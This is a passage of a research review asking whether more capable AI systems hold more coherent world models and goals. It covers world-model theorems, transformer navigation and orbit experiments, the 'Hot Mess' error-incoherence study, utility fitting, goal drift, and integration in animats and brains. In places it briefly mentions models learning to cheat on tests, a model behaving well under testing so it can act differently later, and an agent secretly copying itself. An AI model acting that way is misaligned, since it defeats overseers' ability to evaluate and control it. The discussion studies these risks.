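2. He could make the heading more predictable by always choosing one of them, so he isn't optimal.
3. An optimal helmsman therefore varies his response to a given wind only when the variation makes no difference. If he is also as simple as possible, he doesn't vary it at all.

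The simplest optimal helmsman has one fixed response to each wind. Conant and Ashby call him a model of the wind because a rule links each state of the wind to a state of the helmsman. By this standard, a card with a separate steering instruction for each of four winds is also a model.

The theorem proves less than its title claims. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that the proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". The proof also allows a regulator to respond the same way to every disturbance. If a boat has a keel so heavy that no wind can turn the boat, a helmsman who never touches the rudder regulates it perfectly and counts as a model of the wind. For this reason, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does not accept the theorem as meaningful evidence that an agent has a model of its environment.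 The original proof also assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, according to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026). *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls the theorem's premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* proves a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. Whenever an agent succeeds at regulating something, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the beliefs may be trivial and the observer doesn't have to interpret the agent this way, so the result falls short of what a defender of coherence means by a coherent model.

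### Theorems about capable agents

Newer theorems assume agents that can do much more than keep one outcome steady. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it still makes good decisions after its environment changes. For example, if someone pushes a barometer's needle down, a forecaster can still predict the weather well only if she treats a low reading as a sign of storms and not a cause of them.

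The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose the forecaster bets on "storm" or "calm" and wins the same prize whenever she is right. A questioner tells her that something may prevent any storm tomorrow, and that otherwise the weather will take its usual course. She bets on a storm until the chance of this interference reaches 37.5%, and then switches to "calm". The two bets are equally good at the switching point, so the chance of a storm there is 50%. That is 62.5% of the usual chance, so the usual chance is 80%. If the switching point stays the same when someone moves the needle by hand, the needle doesn't affect the weather.

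The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must decide well under every mixture of changes from a large class, and its decisions must not affect the environment, so the theorem fits forecasting better than control. The proof also excludes a few finely balanced environments in which a cause makes no difference to the agent's expected success. The recovered model covers only the causes that matter to the agent's success. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the model is approximate and may leave out weak causes.

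Richens, Abel and colleagues studied agents that do affect their environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep looking at it and needs no internal copy. Richens and colleagues proved that looking is not enough for an agent that achieves a wide range of multi-step goals.

Suppose a robot will push a stiff door ten times, and each push has an 80% chance of opening it. The robot succeeds if it takes the left corridor first and the door opens at most *r* times, or if it takes the right corridor first and the door opens more than *r* times. The right corridor is better when *r* is 7, with a 68% chance of success, and the left is better when *r* is 8, with a 62% chance. An observer who sees a perfect robot switch corridors between these two values can infer that the door opens between about 74% and 84% of the time, and longer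 sequences of pushes narrow that range.

In general, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in the agent's goals, and δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If δ is 0.2, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best agent could. For an event with an 80% chance, the error is then at most 0.2 when n is 11, 0.06 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one has an error of at most 0.06 when n is 1,001.

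The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The environment's rules must stay the same, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions and extends the result to less general agents. Richens and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them, but the models recovered from them were still fairly accurate on average. The models became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

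An agent whose goal depends only on the next step does not need a coherent model of the world. If the right-hand door opens more often than the left-hand one, it is the best choice whether it opens 80% of the time or 60%.

These theorems strongly support the idea that broad competence requires accurate information about the environment, but the information need not be coherent in Vieira's sense. In the 20-state test, a full model is a list of 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state, and none has to explain another. The method also relies only on behaviour, so two agents that always act alike count as having the same model, however differently they work inside. Richens and colleagues say that they have not shown that an agent uses its model to plan.

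### Navigation in Manhattan

Much of the evidence against a link between performance and coherence comes from networks that predict sequences and pursue no goals. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn without a map. They trained one network on shortest routes and another on random walks.

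The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the rules of its world if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence. But a network can come very close to meeting this standard and still have learned almost nothing. In their example, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that ignores the board when picking a column makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

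They therefore used a harder test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible from there. A perfect map scores 1. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The map that best fitted the second network's routes included streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also drew a map from real routes with random errors added at the same rate. It looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

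The researchers also forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The first network shows that good prediction on familiar routes doesn't guarantee a coherent map. Someone who defines intelligence by results can accept this, because the lack of a coherent map led to bad results as soon as conditions changed. The second network is a harder case for them because it coped with a detour at half of all turns, even though its map was still partly incoherent.

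Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in the language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every one of their puzzles about how three people were seated, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

The astronomer Johannes Kepler used the ellipses that planets follow to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers falling objects and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns this law.

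Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. A network that already represented masses and distances should learn this from few examples, because by Newton's law the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

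The network predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which leaves out distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why. Networks trained to predict moves often got the pieces on the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Training on the next move does little to make a network distinguish two boards that allow the same moves. The difference may affect later moves, but apparently not often enough for these networks to learn it fully.

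Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them. The models had to predict the other 440 values without being told that the numbers were forces. They mostly did poorly. Unlike the small network, these models had been trained on text about Newton's law, so they most likely failed because they didn't apply it. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now more than a year old.

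### A reply about the design of the network

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame much of the orbit network's failure on how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate symbols. The network therefore had to learn which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it had little chance of finding Newton's law.

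Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network received. To find out what the network represented, they used linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. A score of 1 means the probe's estimate is exact.

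| Past positions available | Score for forces | Score for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given only two of a planet's positions can work out the planet's speed and direction. The planet would move in a straight line if no force acted on it, so the network has to calculate the sun's pull to predict where it goes next. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

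This reply weakens the earlier result, because a change of design was enough to produce an orderly model. But the network that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately, since a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Researchers choosing by accuracy alone would have picked Kepler's model over Newton's.

Liu and colleagues also set an easier problem. In their simulations the sun's pull depends only on the planet's position, whereas the earlier network had to handle stars and planets of many different masses. And a probe shows only that a quantity is present in a network, not that the network uses it. Partly for this reason, Vafa and colleagues had avoided probes and looked at how their network generalised.

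Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network with Newton's kind of model could cope with situations very unlike its training. One could test this by giving a planet a sudden push. A network that predicts from the last two positions should recover after two new observations, but a network that fits one ellipse to the whole path would make wrong predictions until it stopped using positions from before the push.

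### The same picture from different networks

In the navigation and orbit experiments, a disordered model eventually caused mistakes. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that behave practically identically on every possible input.

The two networks have the same layout of neurons, and each draws a picture of a skull by calculating the colour of every point from its coordinates. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from random variations. The researchers trained the second network to copy the finished skull with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its error.

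Every neuron also produces a value for each point, so the researchers could draw each neuron's output as an image. In the bred network, the same neurons compute the left and right sides of the skull from an early layer, and different neurons handle features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the two sides match only at the final layer. Changing single connections in the bred network opened the skull's mouth wider or made one eye wink. Similar changes to the copy produced meaningless distortions.

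Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts do the same job, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesise that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, perhaps even in large language models. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese.

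The skulls show that two systems can behave alike but be organised differently. The theorem of Richens, Abel and colleagues could not be used to distinguish such systems, since it recovers a model from behaviour alone. A defender of coherence can say that the bred network understands symmetry and the copy doesn't, but someone who judges only by present results has to rank them equally.

Kumar and colleagues think the difference affects what a network can learn next. If they are right, someone who defines intelligence as adaptation would also prefer the bred network. But changing connections by hand gives only indirect evidence about learning. A more direct test would be to train both networks to draw a new face and compare how many examples each needed.

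The comparison is also weak evidence of how common the problem is. Kumar and colleagues describe their paper as a position paper and the pictures as a toy domain. People chose the bred pictures one generation at a time, which may have favoured networks that vary in orderly ways, while the copy only had to match a finished picture. Kumar and colleagues accept that behavioural signs of fracture can fade or disappear as language models grow, but add that the fracture might remain inside. That is possible, but it means that correct answers can never be evidence against their hypothesis, so researchers have to test it by looking at how a large model works internally.

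### What would settle the question

The networks in the navigation and orbit experiments had between about 90 million and 1.5 billion parameters and learned from one kind of data, so their failures may not carry over to current leading models. A model such as GPT-6 Astra, which can learn the rules of unfamiliar games, comes closer to the broad competence that the theorems assume. But its scores don't show how it is organised, because networks organised in different ways can produce the same output, such as the same perfect picture.

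A convincing experiment on such models would need several parts:

1. Researchers invent a world whose rules they know but which no model has met in training, such as a city or a system of planets with a different law of gravity.
2. Several models learn to predict it equally well under ordinary conditions.
3. The researchers change the world by closing streets or adding a second sun. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains why this matters: two networks can be equivalent on observed data and disagree once someone intervenes.
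4. They look inside each model for the mechanisms that represent streets or forces, and alter those mechanisms to check that the model relies on them.

If the models that handled the changes always relied on shared mechanisms, and damaging those mechanisms made them fail across many tasks at once, that would be good evidence that broad performance and coherence go together in practice. But if even one model handled the changes equally well with separate mechanisms for each situation, the two families of definition would give different results not only for a picture of a skull but also for a highly capable system.

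The researchers would also have to decide beforehand how much a mechanism must unify. An ellipse unifies the positions in one orbit, while Newton's law of gravitation unifies every orbit with the fall of an apple. A network that fits ellipses would pass if they required only a coherent account of each orbit, but fail if they required one account of all motion under gravity.

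## Do more capable systems pursue more consistent goals?

When writers on AI safety call a system "coherent", they usually mean that it pursues consistent goals, not that its beliefs fit together well. A system can have an accurate model of the world and still pursue different goals from one day to the next.

Goal consistency affects how a capable system could cause harm. A system that steadily pursues a goal its developers never intended may find ways around the obstacles they set, while one without a stable goal is more likely to cause accidents. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Running a task several times and comparing the results would help catch a distractible system, but not one that makes the same wrong choice every time.

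### The 2023 survey

Many arguments about the dangers of very intelligent AI assume that it would also be very consistent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher who later worked on *The Hot Mess of AI*, doubted this, because people are apparently the most intelligent animals and often undermine their own plans. In 2023 he ran a small survey, which Hägele and colleagues describe:

1. Four people drew up lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entries in all.
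2. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence. He asked them to judge capability and to ignore how effectively each one used it.
3. Six people ranked all 60 by coherence. He asked how well a single fixed utility function could explain each one's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how far it was from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

Sohl-Dickstein had some people rank a list of living creatures, organisations and machine learning models by intelligence, and had others rank it by coherence, without telling any of them his hypothesis. In all three categories, those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

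The survey measured impressions. Participants broadly agreed about intelligence but disagreed a lot about coherence, so they may have interpreted the coherence question in different ways. People also find it harder to follow the plans of a more intelligent creature. A crow may seem less consistent than a sea anemone only because we understand less of what the crow is doing.

The question also combined separate ideas. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* distinguishes having complicated goals from working against oneself. A woman who runs a bakery, sings in a choir and campaigns for a bypass has no single goal, but these activities don't interfere with each other. A man who keeps joining a gym and giving up undermines himself. More intelligent beings can pursue more kinds of goals, which could explain the negative correlation even if they undermine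 themselves no more than others do.

### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced impressions with measurements. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their own average. The researchers define the model's error-incoherence as variance divided by error. This ratio is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

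Suppose three coding agents each write a program many times, and four automatic tests check every version. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the target is 1 on every test. Agent A always fails the same test. Agent B also fails one test each time, but a random one. Agent C fails each test once in a hundred attempts.

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
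| Agent B | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Agent C | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Agent B passes each test 75% of the time, so its average score on each is 0.25 too low, which gives a squared bias of 0.0625. The rest of its error is variance. Agent C makes by far the fewest mistakes but has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure depends on the pattern of the mistakes, not their number.

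The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so these models are now well behind the leading ones. The tasks were:

- GPQA and MMLU, which are multiple-choice tests of advanced science and general knowledge.
- SWE-bench, in which agents fix faults in real software and automatic tests check the result, as in the example.
- Questions about attitudes relevant to safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected.
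- An artificial task for small networks, which learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

In every setting, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore compared each model's shorter and longer attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent.

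This doesn't establish that long reasoning causes inconsistent errors, since a model may reason for longer because it is already switching between answers. When the researchers allowed more reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to a question also reduced error-incoherence, as expected, because random errors partly cancel out, but this method can't be used for actions that an agent can't undo, such as permanently deleting a file.

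Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy MMLU questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate on all the questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

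The small networks had about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. The larger of these had much less bias but only somewhat less variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

They conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently, more like an industrial accident than the pursuit of a hidden goal. They make an exception for goals that developers train by mistake. If a company rewards a model for passing tests and the model learns to cheat on them, further training may make it cheat more consistently.

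### Objections to the hot mess paper

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes the claims about size and future AI but mostly doesn't challenge the result about reasoning length. It points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. In a reply, a member of the "Hot Mess" team says that two of the three main comparisons show a robust rise in incoherence with intelligence. But those two are the 2023 survey and the experiment with small networks, neither of which measured a full-sized language model. In its blog post, the team now calls the relationship "inconsistent", which fits the evidence better.

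A more serious problem is that bias need not come from a wrong goal. Someone who always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia makes a consistent error because she has a false belief. The post makes this point about the small networks, whose bias came from a lack of ability. Most of the experiments therefore measure how consistent the mistakes are, which is only indirect evidence about how consistent the goals are.

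The post also discusses a hypothetical, very capable model that makes few errors, nearly all of them variance, much like Agent C, and the question of why this should be reassuring. The team member replies that such a model would be safer because, when it strayed from the goal it was trained on, its copies would stray in different directions. This is reasonable if the tests cover the situations in which a wrong goal would affect behaviour. The team member classes deception as bias, but researchers can count only the outcomes they observe, so a model that behaved well under testing in order to act differently later would show hardly any bias.

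Another commenter observes that variation can be the best strategy. A footballer who always shot penalties to the left would be easy to stop. The paper's tasks mostly have one correct answer, so this hardly affects its results, but researchers would have to adapt the measure for games, negotiation or creative writing.

Companies are competing to make agents work on longer tasks, and the evaluation organisation METR has found that the length of task AI systems can complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019, and faster more recently. This progress is compatible with agents becoming less coherent, because an agent can fail less often while a larger share of its remaining failures is random, as a comparison of agents B and C shows.

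Two shorter posts criticise the experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that something other than the models could explain the results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

In another reply, the team concedes that the word "coherence" caused much of the confusion and proposes "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout.

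### Preferences and utility functions

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came to what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that larger models have more coherent values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each option. They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices:

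probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility from one choice to the next, and Φ turns a difference into a probability using the standard bell curve. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a goldfish 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. If their averages were equal, it would choose each half the time.

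The utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a goldfish, the goldfish to a tortoise, and the tortoise to the parrot. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they satisfy completeness and transitivity, two of the four axioms in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. They measured how decisively a model chose as a sign of completeness, although complete preferences can include indifference.

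Their formula treats inconsistent choices as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes this. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings, each a third of the time:

- parrot, goldfish, tortoise
- goldfish, tortoise, parrot
- tortoise, parrot, goldfish

It will choose the parrot over the goldfish, the goldfish over the tortoise, and the tortoise over the parrot, each two-thirds of the time. Every ranking is consistent, but no single set of utilities with noise could produce these choices. The paper finds that inconsistencies remain when the wording and order of the questions stay fixed, so the way researchers ask does not fully explain them.

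One of the paper's tests is too strict for this purpose. If a model usually prefers the parrot to the goldfish and the goldfish to the tortoise, the test requires it to choose the parrot over the tortoise at least as often as it makes either of those choices. A model with a single ranking would meet this requirement if every outcome had the same amount of noise. But Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance, so their formula allows some exceptions. A cycle like the one with the three pets would be much stronger evidence against a single ranking.

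Language models are also inconsistent when they estimate what someone else wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If she would pay $20 for a lamp and $12 for a vase, she should accept $8 to swap the lamp for the vase. The models' answers departed from this pattern enough that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. This doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who studied models' own choices between two options rather than their estimates of the exact amounts a person would pay or accept.

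The main doubt about *Utility Engineering* is whether the preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Even Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, reached 93.6%. But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and behaviour, so a model that consistently says it prefers an outcome may not work to bring it about.

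Other researchers study whether agents keep to an assigned goal. In 2025 Arike and colleagues put several language-model agents in a simulated stock market and found that the agents drifted from their goals, mostly because they continued patterns in their own recent history. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) extends this work to newer models and finds that pressure from the context can still undermine an agent's goal. For example, an agent told to reduce emissions might trade for profit instead after reading a long record of profitable trades.

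### Four kinds of consistency

These findings can all be true, because the researchers compared different things.

| What researchers compared | What they counted as inconsistent | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| People's impressions of 60 entities | Mixed goals or self-undermining behaviour | More with higher perceived intelligence |
| A model's repeated attempts at one task | Different errors each time | More with longer reasoning, no regular trend with size |
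| A model's choices between outcomes | Cycles and a poor fit to one set of utilities | Less in larger models |
| An agent's actions and its assigned goal | Drift away from the goal | Still present in newer models |

The same answers can count as inconsistent on one measure and consistent on another. As an example of high error-incoherence, Hägele and colleagues describe a question about being disconnected on which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every attempt. The formula used by Mazeika and colleagues would treat a model that switched between two outcomes in this way as valuing them about equally, which fits a utility function. A model could also choose the parrot every time and still fail a different test each time it wrote a program.

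None of these studies directly shows whether more capable systems pursue more consistent goals. To find out, researchers could give agents of different ability the same long task many times, with opportunities to pursue something else. They could then check whether each agent's departures from the task served the same end every time. An agent that secretly copied itself in every run would worry them more than one that sometimes copied itself and sometimes deleted its own work.

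Even that experiment would not test whether a model's beliefs are coherent. Error-incoherence compares separate attempts, so a model that gave the same self-contradictory explanation every time would score 0. A model's preferences can also fit a utility function even if its beliefs conflict. To detect such conflicts, researchers have to compare the beliefs themselves, as in constraint satisfaction. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) does this for forecasts by agents built from several language models. One model gave one league a 53% chance of winning the 2026 World Series, and another gave the other league 51%. Only one league can win, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. They add up to 104%, so the agent's forecasts conflict whether or not it has a stable goal.

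## Does integrating different parts and views improve performance?

If intelligence is the integration of difference, systems that integrate more should perform better, at least on demanding tasks. For example, an agent built from several language models can draw on more views than a single model has, though it can also contradict itself. Researchers have looked for this link within single systems, in individual people's thinking, and in groups. Many only observed that integration and success occur together, while fewer changed something inside a system to see whether its performance changed too.

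### Evolved animats

In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved simulated creatures, called animats, that had to get through a maze. An animat's brain had 12 on-off units: six sensors, two motors and four internal units that could serve as memory. Each wall of the maze had one door, and a signal in the doorway showed whether the next door was to the right. The signal disappeared once the animat left the doorway, so only an animat with memory could use it.

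Each of 64 runs started with 300 random brains, and the more successful ones left more offspring over 50,000 generations. Among the evolved brains, those that did better in the maze had more integrated information. With one version of the measure, the rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

The researchers selected animats for their success in the maze and never tested the effect of adding integration to a brain. The most successful animats used memory, which has to be connected to the sensors and motors. Memory could therefore have raised both their maze scores and their integration.

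In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) varied how much memory a task required. Their animats had two sensors, two motors and at most four internal units, and had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. In the first task, only the blocks to avoid were wide enough to cover both sensors, so an animat could distinguish the sizes with a single reading, but it still needed memory to tell which way a block was moving. In the fourth task, it had to remember at least three time steps to distinguish the sizes. The researchers followed 50 lines of descent per task for 60,000 generations.

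| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final success | Average correlation of integration with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.50 |

Because the researchers chose the tasks, this is good evidence that a greater need for memory leads to more integrated brains, but weaker evidence that integration improves performance. Thirteen lines solved the first task perfectly, and seven of them ended with brains that had no integrated information. In one of the seven, integration rose early, but success later jumped when the brain lost it. On the fourth task, all eight lines that scored above 90% had integrated brains, and the best brain without integration scored 89.8%.

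A later experiment put animats in groups. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* reports significantly less integration when an animat's success didn't depend on the other animats, which again links integration to the demands of the task.

The limit of four internal units probably matters a lot. A brain without feedback can keep past readings by passing them along a chain of units, but four units allow only a short chain. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, explain that integrated brains did better because they fitted more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections. A larger brain might solve the fourth task without any integration. Researchers could test this by forbidding feedback between units, giving the animats more units and comparing the scores.

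### Brain networks and general intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call what the tests have in common general intelligence, or *g*. In 2018 the neuroscientist Aron Barbey proposed that *g* depends on how the whole brain is connected, not on any one region or network. He described the brain as a small-world network, in which some long-range links connect tight local clusters. In his theory, strong connections give people quick access to what they already know, and weak ones help them reach the unusual brain states that new problems require. This is close to the integration of difference, because specialised regions work together while remaining specialised.

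University of Illinois' *Study* (2022) describes an early test of the theory, in which Barbey's team gave 297 undergraduates problem-solving tests and scanned their brains at rest. *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026) reports a larger test with 831 healthy young adults. Its results supported four of the theory's predictions, including that *g* relies on weak, long-range connections and on a small-world network.

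An abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* reports a conflicting result from 5,937 adolescents. The researchers compared *g* with 17 network measures. Neither small-worldness nor global efficiency, which is high when short paths connect all the brain's regions, was meaningfully related to *g*, although several measures of individual regions were. The two studies' participants differed in age, and the smaller study combined the brain's wiring with its patterns of activity, so both results could be right. But the adolescent study had seven times as many participants, and its result counts against the simple idea that people with more integrated brains are more intelligent.

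Which parts of the brain communicate may matter more than how many connections they have. *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing* found no significant link between intelligence and a region's total number of connections, but it did find a significant positive link between intelligence and how widely those connections were spread across different modules. However, *Intrinsic brain mapping of cognitive abilities* (Di Plinio, Perrucci and colleagues, 2025) associates weaker cognitive skills with integration between the default mode network, which is most active when the mind wanders, and limbic regions, which are involved in emotion.

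Even the strongest associations leave most of the differences between people unexplained. In *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, which covers nearly 39,000 people, the largest coefficients were close to 0.3. A correlation of that size accounts for about 9% of the variation in *g*. The finer claims in Barbey's theory are also in doubt. In *Structural and dynamic functional controllability*, Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026) tested measures of how easily a brain can reach familiar and unusual states. They concluded that the measures overlap too much to tie each one to a separate kind of intelligence.

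These imaging studies only observe people, so their correlations don't establish that brain connections make someone more intelligent. Good health or long schooling could improve both the connections and test scores.

### Synergy in language models

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that researchers use "integration" to mean both redundancy, in which several parts carry the same information, and synergy, in which information is available only from several parts together. Four copies of one bit are highly redundant. In the mixed system described earlier, where C shows whether A and B differ, A and B have synergistic information about C.

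Synergy is closer to the integration of difference, because exact copies can't produce it. Riedl and Rosas give the example of deciding whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, and only someone who combines it with the purpose of the trip will see that they need to take the car.

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for synergy in language models such as Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They recorded how strongly each attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier words) responded while the model wrote 100 tokens. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much synergistic and redundant information persisted from one token to the next. Synergy was highest in the middle layers, and redundancy was highest in the early and late layers. In Pythia-1B,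 this pattern developed only during training.

They then did two experiments on the heads themselves:

- They added random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell further than when they disturbed random heads or redundant ones.
- They trained only half of the heads in a small maths model. When they used reinforcement learning, the model improved more if they trained the most synergistic half than if they trained a random half or the most redundant half. When the model learned from worked solutions instead, the choice made no significant difference.

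Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that learning from worked solutions encourages memorising, which any part of the network can do. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

The experiments are good evidence that these heads matter, but the reason may not be their synergy. Most of them are in the middle layers, which may be important for some other reason. Comparing heads with high and low synergy in the same layer would help separate the two explanations. The researchers also measured only the overall strength of each head's output, and acknowledge that this leaves out much of what a head represents.

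### Forecasters who weigh several perspectives

Tetlock, who helped develop the integrative complexity scale, also collected more than 80,000 political forecasts from 284 experts over about twenty years. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and are a little doubtful of each. The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field. But simple statistical formulas based on past trends did at least as well as the foxes.

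Foxes might forecast better for some other reason, such as being more careful. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers came closer to testing the cause in a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. They randomly assigned volunteers to take a short training course or not, and to work alone or in teams. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy.

Christopher Karvetski and colleagues later analysed the explanations that forecasters wrote. The best forecasters did more to weigh and combine opposing views, and training and teamwork led others to do this more too. But the training also taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, and team members shared information, so we can't credit the improvement to integration alone.

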